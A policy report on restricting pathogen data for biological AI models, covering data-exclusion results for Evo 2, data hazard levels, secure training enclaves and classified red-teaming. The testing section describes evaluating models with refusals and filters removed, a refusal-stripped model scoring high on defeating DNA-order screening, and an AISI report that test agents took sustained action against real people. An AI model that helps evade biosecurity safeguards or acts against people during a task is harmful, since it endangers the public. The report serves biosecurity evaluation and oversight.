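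Wei and colleagues then trained the model further on public viral sequences, and the score rose to 0.164. This was close to the score of ESM 2, an older protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. The further training had therefore undone most of the exclusion's effect on this test.

The recovered ability was still slight. A model with a score of 0.164 would do only slightly better than chance at picking which of two mutations had the larger effect. Wei and colleagues say their results do not show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat.

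Recovery was also uneven. When researchers left one species out of the additional training, the model quickly learned to predict its sequences from those of close relatives. It did much worse with more distant groups of viruses. In one family, its prediction error on the missing group fell by about 20%, and in another it did not fall significantly. This is somewhat reassuring for a government, because data on one group of viruses do not necessarily reveal much about another.

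Wei and colleagues also found that, before any further training, the filtered model's internal numbers already contained useful information about viral mutations. The model presumably learned this from the genomes that its developers left in the training data. This finding is harder to reconcile with the framework, because if models can learn about human viruses from other forms of life, controlling data about human viruses will not completely prevent them from doing so.

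Excluding data appears to have worked better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) concluded that filtering the training data could make an open language model resistant to later tampering. This may be because a language model needs particular facts, which a developer can delete, while a DNA model learns general patterns that many organisms share. But Wei and colleagues tested only Evo 2, so it is too early to say that excluding data generally works less well in biological models.

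Their experiment also depended on public data. Someone who wanted to restore an ability that came from unpublished measurements would have to steal them, repeat the experiments or hope that a model could infer the results. So the weakness of excluding old data is partly a reason to control new data, as long as the new data contain something a model could not infer.

### Trying the framework on invented datasets

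It is easier to see where the framework works by applying it to some datasets. The following examples are invented.

A farming institute sequences the soil bacteria in a thousand fields and records each field's crop yield. The dataset is large and links sequences to yields, but it contains no viruses that infect animals or plants, so it is BDL-0 and anyone could download it.

In a wildlife survey, a university collects viruses from animals, sequences them, and records which species each one came from. Most have never infected a person. The sequences alone would be BDL-1. But the species name is arguably functional data, because it shows which hosts a virus can infect. That could move the dataset to BDL-2. If a few of the viruses belong to families that infect people, an official might want BDL-3 for those entries or for the entire collection.

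Developers face the same uncertainty. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on a wide range of viruses and rates its biosecurity risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans and 1% infect mammals. The BDL definitions leave unclear whether so small a share would matter. Bloomfield and colleagues want later rules to specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two reasonable officials could assign the wildlife survey to different levels.

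A public health laboratory holds viral sequences from patients, identified only by sample numbers. A hospital holds a spreadsheet with the same sample numbers and a record of how ill each patient became. The sequence archive is BDL-1 and the spreadsheet is BDL-0, although privacy rules protect it. Joining them would link viral sequences to disease severity, and the combined dataset would probably be BDL-3.

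Neither institution did anything wrong, and neither could have seen the problem from its own data. Under the proposal, the scientist in charge of a project assigns a level before collecting any data, and a committee reviews the decision. That process would assign the right levels to the archive and the spreadsheet but miss the problem created by combining them.

Public health researchers have good reasons to combine data in this way. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes a model of the COVID-19 virus trained on genetic sequences, the spread of past variants and laboratory results together to help predict how new variants would behave. A rule against combining such datasets would stop this kind of work.

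Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that data providers use software to flag unusual combinations of datasets. This could work if one provider held all the datasets or if providers shared their logs, but not if a researcher downloaded them from unconnected websites. A better solution would be to assign a level to each proposed combination as well as to each dataset, and allow the sensitive ones only inside a TRE.

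Pannu sees one advantage of TREs as giving researchers many datasets in one place, ready for use. But holding more datasets also lets users make more combinations, so the site as a whole may need stronger protection than any single file in it. US classification rules already recognise this effect for compilations of unclassified information, but the BDL framework has no equivalent rule.

### Objections and replies

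The most obvious objection is that the dangerous data are already public. Pannu and coauthors largely accept this, so they concentrate on new data. Their answer is persuasive for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where a new experiment may produce measurements with no public counterpart. It is weaker for BDL-1. If millions of viral sequences are free to download, requiring registration for the next thousand will annoy honest users and barely hinder anyone else. Pannu replies that even small barriers help when the default is anonymous access, but a government with limited money and goodwill should probably start with the highest levels.

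The National Academies say it is not feasible to identify in advance which data give a model a risky ability and remove only those without losing related benefits. For example, a model that predicts whether a virus will cause more severe disease may use the same information as one that checks whether a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. They consider the main alternative, excluding large amounts of data from training, impractical and likely to hinder research.

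The BDL framework avoids part of this criticism because it restricts who may use the data rather than banning training on them. An approved vaccine researcher could still use all of it. But its developers must still decide which types of data are risky, and they accept that they may have chosen wrongly. They want researchers to train models with and without particular datasets and adjust the levels according to the results. So far they have only a few such comparisons, mainly for large groups of viral sequences rather than for the functional data in the upper levels.

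Officials could also apply the levels inconsistently. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US research rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that people interpret differently. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 also use it. They propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board turn the definitions into objective rules and update them regularly, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Without that work, the framework would have the same fault as the old rules.

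Delays would hurt public health scientists most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the framework to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine companies were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

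The framework allows for this, and would lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a significant outbreak. The blog post generally supports the framework, but points out that an expert panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. A government could reduce the delay by setting the conditions in advance, so that restrictions end automatically when, say, several countries report cases, and a panel meets only to decide whether to restore them.

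An outbreak exception would not cover everything vaccine developers need. Pannu herself said that the COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly because scientists had spent years studying the virus behind the earlier SARS outbreak and knew which protein to target. They did this work between outbreaks, when no exception would have applied. The framework would have to give researchers easy access to such data between outbreaks too, because scientists who first see the data in an emergency will not have time to learn from them.

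OpenSAFELY, a trusted research environment (TRE) for patient records that began in England in 2020, is a precedent for keeping sensitive data in a controlled environment. Pannu says it covers 95% of the UK population and that researchers have received it well. It shows that such an environment can be quick and useful during a pandemic. But its users mostly run statistical analyses, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the same approach working for large-scale AI training.

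*The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that closed datasets also leave outsiders unable to evaluate what a model might be capable of. Because Evo 2 is open, independent researchers could check its developers' claim about the missing viruses and discover that the protection was weaker than it seemed. If the data and the model had been inside an enclave, only people admitted to it could have found that out.

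## How would a model be trained inside?

Training a biological model on restricted data takes the same steps as training one in the open: gathering the data, installing the software, running the job and checking the result. A trusted research environment (TRE) puts a control on each step, and a classified enclave adds clearances, accredited machines and stricter rules for moving files.

Neither TREs nor classified sites have much experience training AI models. TREs have a track record mainly with health records, not large AI training runs. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had so far allowed AI models to process classified data but not to be trained on it. The hypothetical countermeasures laboratory might want to fine-tune Evo 2, whose weights are public, on years of its own unpublished test results.

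### Bringing in people, data and software

TREs typically organise their rules under the Five Safes: safe people, safe projects, safe data, safe settings and safe outputs. Bloomfield and colleagues turn these into four requirements for a TRE that trains biological models by combining people and projects into one.

The laboratory's scientists would sign an agreement that ties them to a stated project in the public interest, and would log in with more than a password. Some TREs also require biosecurity training. In a classified enclave, the scientists would also need clearances. They would still need to sign the agreement, because an agency grants a clearance when it trusts the person, without judging whether the experiment is a good idea.

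The TRE next sorts the data by hazard, for example by Biosecurity Data Level, and takes in only what the project needs. Bloomfield and colleagues would rather store derived features, such as counts of short stretches of sequence, than the raw sequences. That suits a statistical study better than training a model like Evo 2, which learns by predicting the next letter of DNA and so needs the sequences. The laboratory could leave out patients' details and suppliers' names, but probably not the sequences.

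*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that fine-tuning usually relies on small, carefully labelled datasets, so someone must also match each sequence to the right test result and set aside some results for evaluation. On a classified system, every file also needs a classification marking, and training would normally have to run at the level of the most sensitive file. A single Top Secret table could move the project to a Top Secret machine, so it is worth checking whether the model needs that table.

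Training software is harder to install in an enclave than on an open machine. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a training program built from several other packages, each with its own dependencies. On an open machine, a scientist can download them all in an afternoon. A trusted research environment (TRE) permits only controlled installation, and in an enclave someone has to inspect the files and carry them in.

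One remedy is a container, a single file that holds a program and nearly everything it needs to run. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) recommends containers for life-science computing but warns that they still depend on compatible drivers on the host machine. The laboratory should therefore build an unclassified copy of the enclave's set-up and test the container there before importing it.

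The starting weights are easy to move. Evo 2's 40.3 billion weights take up about 81 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on a portable drive. The site can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the model's developers published. A match confirms that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the model is safe. The site should refuse weight file formats that can carry executable code.

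### Running the job

In a trusted research environment (TRE), the job runs in an isolated container or virtual machine that nobody can reach from the internet. Scientists don't open the data directly, so the TRE protects the records from its own approved users as well as from outsiders. A classified system relies more on clearance, and people who have met the conditions for access can generally open the file.

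If the laboratory's data are hazardous as well as secret, the enclave should follow the TRE's practice of letting most staff work without seeing raw records. The drawback is that training jobs often fail on a badly formatted record, and somebody has to look at it.

The site logs what happens during training. Alnasir would have the software automatically record each run's dataset and code versions, random seeds, chip type and container. Some TREs also publish a log of every job that uses real data. An enclave could not do this if a job's name would reveal a secret, so an inspector with a clearance would need to read the log instead. Logs can also leak data, because an error message may print the record that caused the error.

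Long training runs save checkpoints, snapshots that let training resume after a fault. Evo 2's main training phase took 516,000 steps, so a site that saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps would have about a hundred. Each would take up about half a terabyte at full precision, because it holds the weights and two more numbers that the training method tracks for each weight. A checkpoint from near the end is almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Alnasir advises treating checkpoints, logs and weights as sensitive data. The laboratory should also delete all but the latest few checkpoints during training.

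### How large a site does it take?

A common rule of thumb for the amount of computing is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. A token is the smallest unit of data the model reads, which for Evo 2 is one letter of DNA. The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction for each token, and about four more to work out how to correct the weights.

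Training Evo 2's largest version takes about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion), which matches the figure from Brixi and colleagues. The developers used 2,048 H100s, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale*. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025), which describes Evo 2's design, uses 10¹⁵ operations a second as the H100's reference speed. If each chip does useful work at 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 32 days.

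Fine-tuning the same model on 10 billion tokens takes only 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1,700 GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). Ten billion tokens is equivalent to 100,000 records of 10,000 letters each, read ten times. The laboratory could do this with sixteen GPUs in less than five days. Eight H100s would be fast enough, but they have 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model and its working figures need about 645 during training.

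The table uses the same speed for other biological models. The figures for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, are calculated from operation counts in Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*. The counts for ESM3 and Evo 1 come from Brixi and colleagues.

| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Time on 16 GPUs |
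|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, full training | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 1,560,000 | 11 years |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 743,000 | 5 years |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10²³ | 96,000 | 8 months |
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10²² | 8,750 | 23 days |
| Evo 2, fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1,700 | 4 days |
| RFdiffusion | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | 150 | 9 hours |

These are minimum times. Real runs take longer because machines break down and chips work less efficiently on very long sequences. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says the Evo 2 run took "several months" on more than 2,000 GPUs. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that Evo 1 took two weeks on 64 GPUs and another two on 128, or about 65,000 GPU-hours. That is more than seven times the figure in the table, though some of the chips may have been slower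 than H100s. Even if the fine-tuning estimate is seven times too low, sixteen GPUs would finish in about a month.

Full training costs far more than fine-tuning. A server with eight H100s typically cost between $250,000 and $350,000 in 2025, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). At those prices, the two servers for fine-tuning cost $500,000 to $700,000, and the 256 servers for full training cost $64 million to $90 million. These figures exclude the building, electricity and guards.

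A government can keep the enclave small by training the general model outside on public data, importing the weights, and doing only the fine-tuning inside. It would need a large secure site only if the restricted dataset were enormous or if no suitable public model existed.

There are exceptions in both directions. Training on long sequences takes far more memory, and NVIDIA's *Evo2 Recipe* reports "small training runs" on sequences of two million letters that still used 512 H100s. But a laboratory could train a model like RFdiffusion from scratch overnight on two servers. Rivera argues that computing power is a poor guide to risk. RFdiffusion takes much less of it to train than AlphaFold 3, but he thinks the ability to design new proteins could be the more hazardous of the two models' capabilities. If he is right, a government cannot use the size of a site's computer to decide how secure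 the site should be.

### The classified machines that exist

The best-documented candidate is Venado, a classified supercomputer operating at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. NNSA (2025), the US agency in charge of the nuclear weapons laboratories, announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's reasoning models. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described it as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world and a shared resource for the agency's laboratories. ExecutiveGov lists "biological threats guardrails" among the subjects Venado is used for.

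Venado's rank can't be converted directly into training time, because the ranking measures high-precision arithmetic and AI training mostly uses low-precision arithmetic. But its GPUs are from the same generation as the H100. By the formula, a biology team with a share of Venado equivalent to 256 H100s would need less than seven hours to fine-tune Evo 2 and more than eight months to train it in full. The nuclear weapons programme would be unlikely to give up that much of the machine for eight months.

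Los Alamos considered this sort of work while Venado was still unclassified. In Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*, published in 2024, a biologist at the laboratory said that training a biological foundation model would be a first step toward learning whether AI suited more critical research.

Most other public news about classified AI is about using finished models. In May 2026 the Pentagon approved AI from eight companies for its secret and most highly classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Running a finished model takes much less computing than training one, so these approvals are weak evidence that the networks could host a training run.

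The closest thing to a plan for classified training comes from the Pentagon, and it was still under discussion in March 2026. AI companies would use staff with clearances to train versions of their models on classified data, which the Pentagon would continue to own. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that the training would use copies of the models in a data centre approved for classified projects. The plan is for military use of general-purpose models, but such a data centre could also be used to fine-tune a biological model.

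### What the finished model remembers

Before the laboratory can decide whether its model may leave, it needs to know what the weights could give away.

Memorisation happens when a model stores a particular training record, not just the general pattern behind many records. Data extraction means recovering such records, either by querying the model or by examining its weights. A weaker attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a given record was in the training data. Even that could matter, because if a foreign government could show that the laboratory had trained on one of its unpublished samples, it would know that somebody had obtained the sample.

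Fine-tuning on a small dataset makes memorisation more likely, because training repeats each record many times. The laboratory can test for it by planting a few random, invented records in the training data. If the finished model assigns these a much higher probability than similar invented records left out of training, it has memorised them and may have memorised real ones too.

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits, with a mathematical guarantee, how much any one record can affect the result. Let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness, *D* and *D′* two datasets that differ in a single record, and *S* any set of possible trained models. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*:

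Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets how far one record can shift the probability of any outcome. When ε is 0.1, the record can raise that probability by at most about 11%. When ε is 5, the record can multiply it by up to 148, which is a very weak guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small allowance added to this limit and should be close to zero. To meet the condition, the training program limits how far each record can move the weights at every step, then adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare patterns.

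Differential privacy is a good defence for patient records, but it does not remove a capability. Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 test results for a stockpiled drug, which failed in 6,000 of them. Changing one result alters the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points, so to publish the rate with a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0, the laboratory need only add noise that is typically about 0.01 percentage points. If it published a failure rate of 60.01%, readers could not tell with confidence how any particular test had turned out, but they would still learn that the drug usually fails.

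The same reasoning applies to a model, although it learns more complicated patterns than a failure rate. The patterns it learns from thousands of records together remain despite the noise, because no single record affects them much. The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records, from ε for one record to 100ε for a hundred.

If the laboratory insisted on a strong guarantee for the dataset as a whole, the model would have to behave almost as if it had never seen the data, and training it would be pointless. To limit a capability, a site has to leave data out of training or control who can use the model afterwards.

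### Four rules for letting a model out

A site could adopt one of four rules for its finished models, or choose among them case by case.

| Rule | What leaves the site | What outside scientists can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No export | Approved summaries | Read the conclusions | Few people can use or check the model |
| Answers only | Replies to individual questions | Use the model without altering it | Enough answers may let someone imitate it |
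| Reduced model | Weights of a smaller or less capable model | Run and alter that model | A missing ability may come back |
| Full release after review | All the weights | Run and alter the full model | Nobody can recall it |

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a ban on exporting raw weights trained on high-hazard data. They evidently still expect some models to leave, because they describe safety tests that developers must pass before taking a model out and limits that developers must accept on its later use. Some TREs already have people who read each output to protect privacy, and Bloomfield and colleagues would extend these checks to dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions.

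Keeping everything inside the enclave is the easiest rule to enforce and the natural one for a project that began with a spy's report, but it would waste most of the value of a model that could help hospitals.

Answering questions takes little hardware. NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b* lists tests of the largest Evo 2 on one or two GPUs, although a sequence of a million letters needs at least eight H100s even with the 7-billion-parameter version. The enclave's lack of an internet connection is the greater obstacle. A TRE could let approved hospital scientists send in questions over the internet, but enclave staff would have to carry the questions in and have every answer reviewed before it left. This might be tolerable for a hospital that wanted twenty drug candidates ranked once a month, but not for a scientist who wanted to try a thousand variations in a morning.

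Rivera explains that scientists without a model's weights can't fine-tune it for a new task or examine it properly. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, researchers complained that even the peer reviewers had not had access to it, and that outside users could make only ten submissions a day. They feared that others would waste time rebuilding the model, as had happened with an earlier version of AlphaFold. Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for today's biological design tools. He thinks that more capable tools may need it, and that the Energy Department's laboratories would be well placed to host them.

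The safety of a reduced model depends on how the laboratory makes it. The laboratory could train a smaller model to imitate the full model's answers, but the smaller model might pick up abilities that nobody had thought to test for. It would be safer to train a second model from the same starting weights and leave the sensitive results out of its training data. With either method, outsiders could restore the missing abilities if they had data that filled the gap. Wei and colleagues restored some of Evo 2's missing ability with public data.

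Full release is reasonable for a model that was trained on low-hazard data and shows no sign of memorisation. Reviewers have to judge the model by its behaviour, so they can find a dangerous ability but can't prove that none exists. If the weights count as classified, someone with the authority to declassify them must also approve the release.

The countermeasures laboratory would probably do best with two models. It could train one on all the data and keep that model inside the enclave. It could train the other only on results that reveal no national weakness, and host it in a TRE where hospitals could query it.

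### Keeping or destroying the weights

When the work ends, the laboratory should keep the final weights, the log, the container and a record of exactly which data it used, and get rid of the rest. Alnasir suggests writing temporary files to encrypted storage or working memory and clearing them as soon as the job finishes. Classified sites normally have to wipe or destroy any drive before it leaves, so they can't simply return a faulty one to the manufacturer.

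Deleting data does not remove what a model has learned from them. If a hospital withdrew its patients' records a year later, the laboratory could delete the files, but the weights would still reflect them. The most reliable remedy is to go back to the starting weights and train again without those records. The laboratory could do this several times at 1,700 GPU-hours per run, but it could not repeat a full training run of 1.6 million GPU-hours for every withdrawal.

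### What the security costs

Running a TRE is expensive, especially with enough computing power for AI, and the machines are only part of the cost. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use, with fees covering some of the running costs.

Software in an enclave quickly becomes outdated. The design that Evo 2 uses trains 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as a standard one on H100s, according to *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*. NVIDIA later rewrote the software so that long sequences no longer exhausted the memory in the most efficient arrangements of chips. A site that took a year to approve such an update would spend that year buying or waiting for hardware that the update would have made unnecessary.

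Replacing a finished model can also be slow. When the Pentagon decided in 2026 to remove Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks, it allowed six months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to the contractor Palantir who said the swap itself was simple. However, an organisation has to test whatever depends on the old model before relying on the new one.

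Engineers may be harder to find than chips. Brixi and colleagues describe the engineering behind Evo 2 as a major investment in its own right. They had to divide the model among many chips, synchronize them and check the numerical precision. The team came from universities, NVIDIA and several smaller companies, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, spent part of a sabbatical working on it. A government could not quickly assemble such a team if every member needed a clearance.

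A developer can reduce the number of cleared engineers it needs by rehearsing the training run outside the enclave. Engineers without clearances could run the whole job on public data, fix what broke and hand over a working container, and a few cleared colleagues would then repeat the run inside. The Pentagon's plan for classified training includes a similar trial on unclassified data. The rehearsal won't catch faults that appear only with the real data, so someone inside must still be able to fix those.

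The results are hard to check. Outside scientists cannot repeat a run on data they are not allowed to see, and even people inside the enclave may get slightly different weights from the same data and code, because chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order. Staff at Los Alamos told Nextgov/FCW that they train several models on the same data and compare the outputs, since they have no good statistical method for estimating a neural network's errors. Fine-tuning three models for this comparison would take only about 5,000 GPU-hours. But three models trained on the same mislabelled test results would produce the same wrong outputs, so the laboratory should also have a second cleared team prepare the data independently.

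## How would models be tested inside?

Classified testing lets a government question an AI model about threats that officials cannot discuss in public. US nuclear weapons experts have tested Anthropic's Claude this way since 2024. No classified biological test is as well documented. Almost all published evidence on whether AI could help someone cause biological harm comes from unclassified work.

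### What secrecy adds to a test

Public tests can include only questions that their writers are willing to publish. Examiners in a classified enclave can also draw on intelligence and a government's unpublished defence research. For instance, if they knew why a foreign weapons project had failed, they could check whether a model would identify the mistake. Publishing that question would help the foreign project.

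Secret knowledge also helps with grading. A model can give a detailed, confident and wrong answer, and a grader who doesn't know the truth may record it as dangerous. Governments hold many of the answers about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic says the sensitivity of the subject makes the risk hard for a private company to assess alone. In biology, university virologists know much of what a grader needs, and many hard questions have no known answer until someone does the experiment. A government helps most where it has its own measurements, such as the unpublished results of the hypothetical countermeasures laboratory.

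Some results are also too sensitive to publish. A transcript in which an expert has marked every correct step is close to a set of instructions, though a score of 70% reveals little.

Examiners can stop developers from training their models on test questions without using an enclave. Scale AI and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, built DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test, and kept the questions private. About 30 models averaged 50% on it, and the best scored 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A biology test could work the same way unless the questions contained secrets.

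### Getting hold of the model

With remote access, examiners send questions over a network to the developer's computers, which return answers. The developer keeps its weights, but examiners could not send a Secret question to an ordinary commercial server. With a weight transfer, the developer gives the enclave a copy of the model. The developer's staff never see the questions, but the company has to trust the government with its most valuable file. As a compromise, the developer can install the model on an accredited system and have its own cleared staff help run it.

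| Arrangement | Secrecy of the questions | Secrecy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to ordinary servers | Poor, because the developer could record them | Good, because the weights stay with the developer |
| Developer runs the model on an accredited system | Good, if only cleared staff can read the logs | Fair, because a second site holds a copy |
| Weights transferred to a government enclave | Very good | Depends on the enclave's security |

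Transferring a model's weights to the enclave allows more thorough tests, because examiners can fine-tune the model as someone who stole it would. But the copy soon goes out of date. Developers often produce several versions before release, and a result for one does not automatically apply to the next. Examiners should record the digital fingerprint of the version they tested and ask the developer which version it released to the public.

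Open-weight models avoid most of this negotiation. Examiners can download one, carry it into the enclave and protect only their questions.

### Switching off the refusals

General-purpose models often don't answer dangerous questions, because developers train them to refuse and add separate filters that block hazardous requests before the model answers. Both safeguards hide what a model can do, so examiners need them removed to measure its ability.

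SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the version meant for launch, with OpenAI's filters off, and a second version that also had its trained refusals removed. In one test of whether a model could defeat the safety checks on DNA orders, the launch version refused to take part, so testing it alone would not have shown whether the model had this ability. The version without refusals scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested, although the approach it found would be inconvenient in practice.

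Examiners sometimes try to correct for refusals by scoring a model only on the questions it answers. If a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its raw score is 28% and its corrected score is 70%. The correction assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the others, which may be false. The corrected score can also rest on very few answers. In some of SecureBio's tests, two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions.

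The people who test a model without refusals need vetting, because that is the version a criminal would most like to use. Anthropic has admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, for example testing models for weaknesses, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The examiners should then repeat the test with refusals turned on, to see what an ordinary user could get. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way after its release, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones correctly. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests.

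### How many clean runs are enough?

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so examiners have to ask it repeatedly. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Examiners can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest value they cannot rule out is:

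*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 20 test runs, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Examiners need 59 clean runs to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. If one run produces a dangerous answer, they need 93 runs in total, with no other dangerous answers, to support the 5% limit.

Even 5% may be too high, because an attacker can ask more than once. At that rate, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in 20 attempts is 64%. A novice might not be able to tell which of the 20 answers was right, but an expert could. The calculation also covers only the questions and phrasings that the examiners tried, and an attacker may find more effective ones.

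Repeating a test takes a lot of time when people do the grading. If a cleared virologist spent an hour on each answer, 59 runs of 20 questions would take 1,180 hours, more than half a working year. This is one reason developers rely on questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests are easy to repeat and compare, but a multiple-choice question about a procedure is a poor test of whether someone could carry it out.

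Tests of agents, which act on their own over many steps, can also affect people outside the test. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and by October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

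An enclave has no internet connection, so an agent inside would find it much harder to do this kind of damage. The agent would also lack the databases and software that an attacker's agent could use, so it might seem less capable than it is. The enclave would need local copies of the most useful databases and software.

### What the developer hears: the nuclear precedent

Examiners cannot always explain why a model failed without revealing secret information. Telling a company which of a model's answers were dangerous confirms that those answers were correct. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic found a way to avoid this problem.

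In April 2024, NNSA experts began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make the model give harmful answers. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Firstpost reports that Anthropic made the work public that November, shortly after President Biden issued a memorandum calling for AI safety evaluations in classified settings.

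After a year of testing, the NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied, ran them through it and sent back the results. The NNSA confirmed which labels were right, and the two sides repeated the process. This let them check the classifier without the NNSA revealing its secrets or Anthropic handing over its customers' conversations.

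Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In preliminary tests it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas harmful conversations are rare in real use. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

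The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on some of Claude's real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared by looking at groups of flagged conversations together. It also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

The red teaming took place in a classified setting, but the classifier works on ordinary commercial traffic. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. A model could still help by finding and explaining public material, but the red-teaming results that might settle the question have not been released.

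A biological version could follow the same steps. Cleared scientists would question the model inside the enclave and write an unclassified description of the conversations that worried them. The company would then use that description to build a filter. The filter would probably raise more false alarms, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask very similar questions. It would not prevent misuse of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

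### CAISI and the British tests

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from across the government can take part and give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

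NIST, which houses CAISI, says that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". This wording allows classified tests but does not establish that any have happened. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) goes further, reporting that the models "will be tested" in such environments. NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified or how many concerned biology. The classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is for cyber capabilities, and so is the voluntary framework that followed in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

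CAISI has since become much less open. In June 2026, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments and to take down the May announcement, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it had no permanent director, was still not publishing, and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

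The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team for chemical and biological risks. The team shares its findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). AISI also publishes some of its methods and results. Its account describes limits on who receives sensitive findings, but not a classified testing site.

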